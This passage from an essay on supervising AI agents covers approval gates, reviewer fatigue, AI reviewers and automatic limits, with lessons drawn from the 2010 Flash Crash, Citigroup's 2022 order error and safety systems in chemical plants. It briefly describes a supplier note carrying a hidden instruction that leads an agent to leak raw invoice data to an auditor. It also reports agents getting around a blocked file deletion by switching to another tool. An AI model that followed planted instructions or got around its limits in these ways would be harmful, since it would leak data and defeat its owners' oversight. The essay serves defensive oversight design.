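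One reply is to limit the worst case as well as the average. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes that an agent should proceed only if its expected loss is below one threshold and its probability of a large loss is below another. The bankrupting action could pass the first test and fail the second. But the second test still requires estimating a probability, and few owners could tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million. Limiting H directly, for instance by keeping less money in the agent's account, is often easier because it works whatever p is.

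Another reply is to give irreversible harm extra weight, because learning from the mistake doesn't help anyone repair it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a strict version, in which an agent must ask a person before any irreversible action, however likely it is to succeed. The rule is a sound default for deleting a database, where waiting an hour rarely matters. It works badly for trading, where every completed sale is irreversible, and in an emergency the delay could be disastrous.

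A weight is more flexible than a ban. An owner could multiply irreversible harm by ten, and choosing that number makes them state how cautious they want to be. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, so the same weight has to apply to D. Otherwise the calculation would favour waiting for permission to cut off a few thousand customers, even if the whole grid failed in the meantime.

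## Choosing which actions wait for approval

An owner can't apply the review rule to every action while the agent is running, so they have to apply it beforehand to kinds of action. The agent may take some kinds alone, must wait for approval before others, and may never take the rest. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. It includes a useful middle group, in which the agent acts and notifies an operator. For fast cascades, the owner also has to consider how quickly an effect spreads.

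### Sorting the actions

The owner can take each kind of action through four questions and stop at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Could one mistake do more harm than the owner can bear, even if a reviewer catches most mistakes? If so, forbid the action. Also forbid actions that weaken supervision, such as switching off a log.
2. Would waiting do more harm than a mistake? If so, let the agent act and notify someone.
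3. Would someone notice a mistake and undo it before other people or programs reacted? If so, let the agent act.
4. How much harm could one action do, counting whatever it might set off? If a lot, make the agent wait. If little, let it act under an automatic limit on the total.

| Action | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the agent's own trading limit | One mistake could bankrupt the owner | Forbid |
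| Delete the only backup | Nobody could restore the data | Forbid |
| Cancel open orders in a falling market | Delay costs more than a mistake | Run and notify |
| Edit a draft report | The owner can restore the old version | Run |
| Change a setting on all 1,000 servers | The whole service could fail at once | Wait |
| Change a setting on one server under close watch | Someone can reverse it before it spreads | Run |
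| Read a stored password | Nobody can make the agent unread it | Wait |
| Sell 300 shares | Others may react, but the sale is small | Run under a limit |

The two server changes may use the same command, so the owner has to sort actions by effect rather than by tool name. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In some, an agent that couldn't delete a file with one tool used another.

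Developers set similar limits, but they are more lenient about read-only requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 56 percent would never give an agent full administrator rights and 62 percent would never let it see sensitive data, but 98 percent were more willing to approve a request if it was read-only. This is worrying because an agent that changes nothing can still expose a password, and a leaked password can do more damage than a deleted file.

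Many owners will want every action to wait for approval. Yan (2026) compared that approach with two others in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group, every action waited for approval. A second group had an AI reviewer that passed routine actions and referred the rest to them. The third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

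The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They stopped only 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for people who approved every action individually and 54 percent for the group with the AI reviewer. When the assistant asked them about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other groups, and the difference from the AI-reviewer group was not statistically reliable after correction. Still, an owner who already knows they would refuse an action should write "never", because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

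### Steps, plans, batches and samples

A reviewer who approves single steps can stop a harmful action before it happens, but may miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, it asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

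People seem to engage more with whole plans than with individual requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Part of that gap must be because most requests are routine, and people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

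Experimental evidence also supports approving plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Plan approval therefore works mainly by preventing problematic actions, and it doesn't cover what the agent does after circumstances change. The agent should ask for approval again when it departs from the plan.

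Batch review lets a person see the combined effect of an agent's finished work, if the changes can wait until then. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access that nobody could undo, such as reading a private key. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual set-up and interrupted the user less.

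The same method can't hold back a trade or an email, although an agent can prepare either as a draft. Large batches are also hard to review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 55 percent of those who answered had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across many files.

Checking a random sample of actions takes the least work but also gives the least protection. If an agent makes ten mistakes in 10,000 actions and someone checks 1 percent of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is about 10 percent. Sampling after the fact can reveal a common fault, such as small orders that are often slightly too large, but it does not protect against a rare action that starts a cascade.

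Most owners will need to approve both the overall plan and certain individual steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent show its plan first, then ask again before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Experienced developers already work somewhat like this. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

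### When nobody answers

An approval gate also needs a rule for what the agent does when no one responds. The agent can wait, give up or proceed, and the right choice depends on what happens while the request is unanswered.

Waiting for approval is fine if the situation won't change, as when deleting an old archive, but it is risky halfway through a task. For example, an agent that buys one share to protect against a fall in another, then waits for permission to complete the trade, leaves its owner exposed to both. An agent should therefore ask before starting anything it can't safely leave half finished.

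Giving up is safer if the agent can first return the system to a safe state. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a simple rule for when a programming agent should give up. In this mode, an AI reviewer checks the agent's actions in place of the user. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person. If the agent is running where no person can answer, the software ends the process. Ending the process works for most programming tasks, but it would be a bad rule for an agent controlling a reactor's cooling water.

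Under the veto arrangement that Inagaki tested for nuclear operators, an action proceeds unless someone objects within a time limit. This suits actions that reduce exposure but not others, because an owner who doesn't respond may be asleep rather than consenting. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or triggering a safe default.

Approval can also come too late. If an agent asks at 3 a.m. to sell at $50 and its owner agrees at 7 a.m., the price may have fallen to $40. Requests should therefore expire, and Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if any detail of the action changes after the review.

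### How carefully people read requests

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. We can't tell from public reports how often review fails, because few people report the disasters that a reviewer prevented.

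In surveys, many developers say they approve agents' requests without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who check the code carefully don't reliably check the actions that produce it. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

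Measured behaviour looks much worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

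These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner would. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative, so it had an interest in the result. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss for these reasons, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

Scrutiny may also decline more slowly, over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents. Between the earliest and latest tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they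 didn't measure code quality directly and couldn't rule out that the agents' code had improved.

### Turan's model of a tired reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make an agent more dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests and then gets steadily worse. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ is:

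r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25, 60 percent of dangerous actions at the 45th request, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a programming agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases. Simple rules and a language model scored the risk of each action. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions it was safest to send to the reviewer.

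| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

Sending every action to the reviewer works worse than sending only some, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. But if the system sends too few, dangerous actions with low risk scores go ahead without review.

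Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it. Because the model assumes that reviewers get worse as they tire, it is not surprising that the best share is below 100 percent, and an owner can't use the model to work out how many requests a real person can handle. The model also leaves out recovery after a break. Turan labeled two thirds of the actions in the set as dangerous, a far higher proportion than in ordinary work.

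The most misleading assumption is probably that a fresh reviewer catches every error. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so giving them fewer requests would not have been enough to make them reliable. An owner can plant errors early and late in a shift to measure how the share that reviewers catch changes.

### Citigroup's warnings and blocks

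In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed warnings about the orders, but Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the trader could override them all without scrolling down to read the whole list. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the trader overrode the warnings without recognising the error.

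Two hard blocks, which nobody could override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. Another pop-up then showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The system that carried out the trades blocked seven more orders and passed on the remaining $189 billion. Better Regulation reports that by the time the trader cancelled, the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges. Some European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

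In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million for breaching PRA rules, including the one on controls for algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The warnings failed because they relied on the person who had just made the mistake, which Bridges would not count as a safeguard in a chemical plant. The hard blocks worked without anyone noticing the error, but they rejected only parts of the basket, and the FCA criticised the lack of one that would have rejected all of it. A person has to judge a warning about an unusual price because a trader may have good reasons to override it, but an order thousands of times larger than intended needs a block because no explanation would make it acceptable.

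### Requests that show consequences

The final pop-up showed the trader the total effect, which was the right kind of information, but it still failed. Showing consequences can nevertheless help people judge a request. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to decide on six harmless and six forbidden actions. The simplest screen briefly described the action, and another added the exact details of the command.

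The other two screens contained the same facts as each other, including the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far. One listed the events in order, while the other connected them and stated the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor.

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
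|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log in order | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden actions with either screen.

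Better requests also take longer. At the median times, 100 short descriptions would take 27 minutes and 100 consequence statements 55. An owner has time for that only if few actions need approval. Each consequence statement also has to be correct, and the software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect violations missed about 11 percent of them in tests.

### AI reviewers for routine actions

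An AI reviewer can reduce the number of approval requests without leaving all other actions unchecked. In Anthropic's automatic mode, the agent can read files and search without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can usually restore them. Most other actions go to the AI reviewer, which first applies a quick filter that tends to block too much, then reasons more carefully about anything the filter flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

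Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

| Stage | False alarms in 10,000 real actions | Misses in 52 real dangerous actions | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Both stages | 0.4 percent | 17 percent | 5.7 percent |

The 17 percent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

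In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the AI reviewer had blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers approved. The reviewer missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers had checked every command the reviewer allowed, they would have caught about 5 percent of its misses. Anthropic made automatic mode the default for many users in August, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow.

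However, the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because edits inside the project skip the reviewer. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives that rate as 81 percent of the actions the system should have blocked. An AI reviewer may also miss the same dangers as the agent.

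Even an AI reviewer that finds every problem may not prevent harm if a person makes the final decision. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Owners should therefore let the AI reviewer refuse actions they already know they would reject, and have it ask a person only when the decision depends on something that person knows, such as what they meant by an ambiguous instruction. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

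## Setting automatic limits for what happens too fast for people

Some actions are too fast for any reviewer, human or AI. An automatic limit is simpler. It compares a number, such as the value of an order or the temperature of a reactor, with a threshold, and blocks, slows or stops the agent when the number crosses it. Because the limit works outside the agent, nothing the agent writes can change the result. The owner makes the hard decisions beforehand: what to measure, where to set the threshold, and who may restart the agent.

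### Six kinds of limit

The limits below are listed roughly in the order they act, from when the agent proposes an action to when someone has to stop everything.

| Limit | What it measures | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on a single action | Size, price or target of the action | The action exceeds the bound | Before the action happens | Nobody needs to, and the agent can propose something smaller |
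| Limit on rate or running total | Actions per minute, or money committed so far | The next action would exceed the cap | Before the next action | A rate limit clears with time, but the owner resets a total |
| Staged release | Errors on the first machines to receive a change | Errors rise above normal | Minutes to days per stage | The engineer responsible for the change |
| Timed pause | How far and how fast something moves | Too large a move in too short a time | Almost at once, for seconds or minutes | The clock |
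| Shutdown to a safe state | How close the system is to danger | The measurement reaches a set point | Seconds to minutes | A qualified operator who has found the cause |
| Kill switch | Nothing, unless a monitor is connected to it | A person or monitor decides to stop | Under a second to minutes | Someone senior to the person running the agent |

A limit on the size of each action can stop an absurd order, such as Citigroup's $444 billion basket, but it lets through any number of small ones. A rate limit restricts their total. If an agent may commit b dollars at once and r dollars a minute after that, it can commit at most b + rt in t minutes. With b at $100,000, r at $30,000 and an owner who needs 30 minutes to respond, the agent can commit at most $1 million before the owner responds. This bound holds however badly the agent behaves, so the owner doesn't have to estimate how often it is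 wrong. The bound doesn't include the effects that the agent's actions set off elsewhere.

Staged release works only if a fault appears before the next stage begins. Suppose an agent changes a setting on one server, then on 10, 100 and 1,000, an hour apart. A fault that appears within 30 minutes affects one server, but a fault that takes four hours to appear reaches all of them. The stages also have to be separate in practice. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some work for paying customers. Error rates in ChatGPT's search were higher than normal for about 35 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

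### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example of a timed pause comes from American futures trading. In September 2010, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

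High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly, bought many of these contracts and soon sold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program sold faster when trading volume rose, so it sped up even when contracts were just passing from firm to firm. If each contract it sold led to k trades in the next minute, it would respond by selling another 0.09k contracts. This 0.09k is a branching number, and it exceeds 1 when k is more than about 11. Nobody knows what k was that afternoon, but volume was a poor guide to how much real buyers wanted.

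The E-mini's price fell by about 3 percent in four minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

The exchange designed this pause to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. The software paused trading when these orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could occur, so no sale could trigger another. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

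Nobody can work out what is wrong with a market in five seconds, and programs presumably placed many of the new buy orders. The pause interrupted the feedback, and people had time in the calmer minutes that followed to check their data and systems and decide whether to trade. An automatic intervention can therefore give people time to use their judgement, even if the intervention itself is too short for anyone to think.

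Individual shares had no comparable pause, and some kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Part of the trouble came from other automatic limits, the programs that many high-frequency firms used to suspend their trading when prices moved strangely. Each suspension may have protected the firm, but it also removed a buyer from the market. The disconnections of Spain's power plants in 2025 had a similar effect. An owner who sets a limit on an agent should therefore ask what happens if everyone else's agents reach the same limit in the same minute.

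### Disagreement about the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the official emphasis on one large seller. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and that the fund sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. This last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume makes up only 4.5 percent of the current minute's if volume is doubling each minute. We should therefore expect a low share in a rapidly growing cascade.

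Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. High-frequency traders kept the same pattern of buying and selling when prices collapsed, but slower market makers changed theirs. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In an earlier version of the work, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse.

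*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests another mechanism. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the cheaper of two markets and sell in the other, which keeps prices in line. If they stop, a large seller can rely only on the buyers in one market. American prosecutors pointed to another possible cause in 2015, when they charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao later pleaded guilty to that practice, but other researchers think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. One of the two researchers behind the arbitrage study wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood.

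The pause worked without anybody knowing the cause, which is encouraging for anyone designing a limit. It responded to the price movement, which was the same under all of these accounts. A single recovery doesn't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, and CME Group was praising its own product when it credited the pause. But the regulators' advisers also thought it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. They warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, when traders would need time to absorb real information.

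### Price bands and market-wide halts

American regulators extended pauses to individual shares within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the rules of June 2010 required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the preceding five minutes. The first halt came on 16 June, after three erroneous trades moved the price of shares in the Washington Post Company. All trading in the shares stopped to deal with the errors.

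From 2013 the exchanges replaced these halts with price bands, which block an order at an absurd price without stopping other trading. For most shares, the bands lie 5 or 10 percent above and below the average price over the last five minutes, and the exchange refuses trades outside them. Trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, and the pause lasts five minutes.

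Under a separate rule for the whole market, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index drops 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. According to Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*, the same three percentages applied to index futures in April 2025, and the 13 percent halt doesn't apply after 3:25 p.m. in New York.

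These halts took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed them for the exchanges, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can rerun those days without the halts for comparison, so this conclusion rests on the judgement of people who know the system well.

The futures exchange still uses very short pauses, now through a system called Velocity Logic that tracks how far and how fast a price moves. According to Topstep Brokerage, a pause typically lasts two to ten seconds, and the system cancels the aggressive orders that caused it. A limit on speed has to work when prices rise as well as when they fall. Databento's *Market halts, volatility interrupts, and price bands* takes its example from 9 April 2025, when news of a pause in American tariffs sent share prices up sharply.

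These protections may not all apply when an agent trades at three in the morning. The exchanges designed the share price bands for regular trading hours. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes an overnight limit of 5 percent in either direction on certain index futures, but that limit doesn't apply to individual shares. The agent's owner can add a simple limit, such as forbidding any sale at more than 3 percent below the last closing price.

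### Duties on the firms that trade

Exchange-wide limits act after orders arrive. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, makes brokers act earlier. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders beyond preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition within a short time. The broker, not its customer, must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

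The rule largely lets the broker choose the threshold, and a written threshold is no use unless software enforces it. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. A limit that protects one party can also be far too loose to protect another. A large broker might reasonably block any order over $1 million to protect its own finances, but that would not help a customer whose agent is about to lose $5,000 of savings.

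The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading are more detailed. The technical standard RTS 6, which firms have had to follow since 2018, covers most of the kinds of limit in the table above.

| Kind of limit | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Single action | Caps on the price, value and volume of each order |
| Rate | Caps on messages sent, and a count of how often a strategy has run |
| Staged release | Limits on the number of instruments, orders, positions and markets when an algorithm starts live trading |
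| Monitoring | Alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them |
| Kill function | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders on any or all markets |

Once a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system switches itself off until a named member of staff turns it back on. This would probably have stopped Knight's repeating orders early, whatever the reason for the repetition.

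The five-second deadline covers only the alert. In the earlier example of a trading loss that doubles every five seconds, the loss would double before the alert appeared and keep doubling while someone read it. The kill function, like Robinhood's kill switch, leaves the firm holding everything it has already bought. A firm that uses agents therefore also needs a plan for reducing those holdings, and people usually have time to decide how to do that themselves.

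European exchanges must also halt trading when prices move sharply. A 2024 directive, which member states had until September 2025 to put into law, requires the exchanges to publish the principles they use to set the main parameters of those halts. This helps an agent's designer plan for the halts, but it also means that every agent can take the threshold into account, which may have drawbacks as well as benefits.

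### Safety systems in chemical plants

Chemical plants use one system to run the process and a separate one, called a safety instrumented system, to stop it. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. It takes no action during normal operation. When a measurement reaches a preset limit, it moves the plant to a safe state, and an operator must find the cause before restarting.

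The reactor from the earlier example shows how to choose a set point. It normally runs at 80°C, and nobody can stop the reaction above 130°C. Emergency cooling takes four minutes to work. If the temperature rises by a steady 2°C a minute, a system that opens the emergency valve at 110°C has ten minutes. But if the rate starts at 2°C a minute and doubles with every 20°C rise, only about two and a half minutes remain at 110°C, and the cooling arrives too late. A set point of 100°C leaves just over four and a half minutes, which is barely enough. The 110°C limit would pass every test done at the steady rate, even though it is too high for the accelerating reaction it is meant to stop.

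The standard IEC 61511 grades a safety function by how likely it is to fail when needed. It calls the grades safety integrity levels.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Most of the chance that an automatic limit fails when needed comes from faults that nobody notices until the next test. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the chance of failure is about λT/2. A sensor that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and is tested every year fails about 1 time in 100. Testing it every three months reduces that to 1 in 400. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's spending cap, which its owner can test every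 month by attempting a transaction that the cap should block.

Adding sensors also helps, but their arrangement matters because a sensor can cause a false trip, which is a shutdown with no real danger. Suppose each sensor does this once every ten years.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing real danger | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| Either of two sensors can stop the plant | 1 in 7,500 | Once in 5 years |
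| Two of three sensors must agree | 1 in 2,500 | Hardly ever |

These figures assume that sensors fail independently. If one hidden fault in ten affects all the sensors at once, perhaps because one technician miscalibrated them all, the chance of missing real danger rises to about 1 in 1,000 in both of the last two arrangements. Three AI monitors built on the same language model would probably share far more than a tenth of their faults.

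Independence is also the main reason an agent shouldn't be able to change the settings of its safety system. If it can, a single misunderstanding could lead it both to cut the cooling water and to raise the temperature at which the emergency valve opens. Even a well-meaning agent, told to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, might conclude that 110°C is a better set point than 100°C. The agent should be able to read the set point, and perhaps recommend a change to an engineer, but it shouldn't have access to the password or key needed to change it.

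That barrier was missing in 2017, when attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code. The controllers had a physical key to prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed it. A mistake by the attackers seems to have made the controllers shut the plant down, which led engineers to discover the intrusion. A protection can be installed but not in use, so a supervisor should check the actual position of such switches instead of relying on the design documents.

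### False trips and systems with no safe state

An automatic limit does harm when it trips unnecessarily. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall at the opening, the American price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. The pauses may have hindered the traders who could have corrected the funds' prices, because it was hard to keep a fund's price in line with its contents while the fund or some of its shares had stopped trading.

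People often respond to false trips by loosening the limit or switching it off. An owner can estimate how often a proposed limit would trip falsely by running it against the agent's past records. If a cap would have stopped 40 legitimate tasks and one error in the last month, staff will soon look for a way around it. A tighter cap on fewer kinds of action may stay in place longer.

Stopping is hardest to justify where no safe state exists. Even a nuclear reactor, a common example of a system with a safe state, needs cooling for a long time after shutdown because its fuel goes on producing heat. A limit that stops an agent between two offsetting trades exposes its owner in the same way as waiting for approval there. Several fallbacks are possible:

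- A trading system can refuse orders that increase exposure and still accept those that reduce it.
- A plant can switch from the agent to a simple controller that holds the current temperature.
- A computer system can become read-only, so that doctors can still see records that nobody can alter.

None of these fallbacks is completely safe. The simple controller may hold a temperature that is already too high, and reducing exposure means selling into a falling market. The limit will act before anyone can choose a fallback, so the owner has to choose one for each system in advance and rehearse it.

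### China's four days with a circuit breaker

A badly placed limit can also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would end it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon. Trading resumed after the pause, and within a few minutes the day's loss had reached 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January the same sequence ended trading less than half an hour after the opening. The authorities suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

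China's securities regulator partly blamed a magnet effect. As the index's fall approached 5 percent, investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, which brought the halt closer. Once trading resumed, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop them from selling until the following day. The American thresholds of 7 and 13 percent are three times as far apart.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a paper by the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models this effect mathematically. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they have to cut them before it starts. The price then falls towards what the most pessimistic investors will pay. The circuit breaker lowers prices, raises volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold for a halt. The effect grows as the threshold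 gets closer. These investors are rational, so the effect doesn't depend on panic.

The model shows that the magnet effect is possible but not how much of China's fall it explains. Investors also faced weak economic news, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The American halts of March 2020 don't seem to have caused a comparable rush, although the wider gap may be one reason. Trading agents could strengthen the effect, because a program can continuously monitor how close the market is to a published threshold and sell within milliseconds.

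The length of the halt probably matters as much as the gap. Investors have little reason to rush ahead of a five-second pause, but a strong reason to avoid being locked in overnight. Short pauses and price bands should therefore come first, and a long closure should apply only at a threshold the market rarely approaches.

### How quickly a kill switch works

AI companies are now publishing halt times for their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stopping a research job's output takes at most 35 seconds from the decision to halt it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this across the company's research computers.

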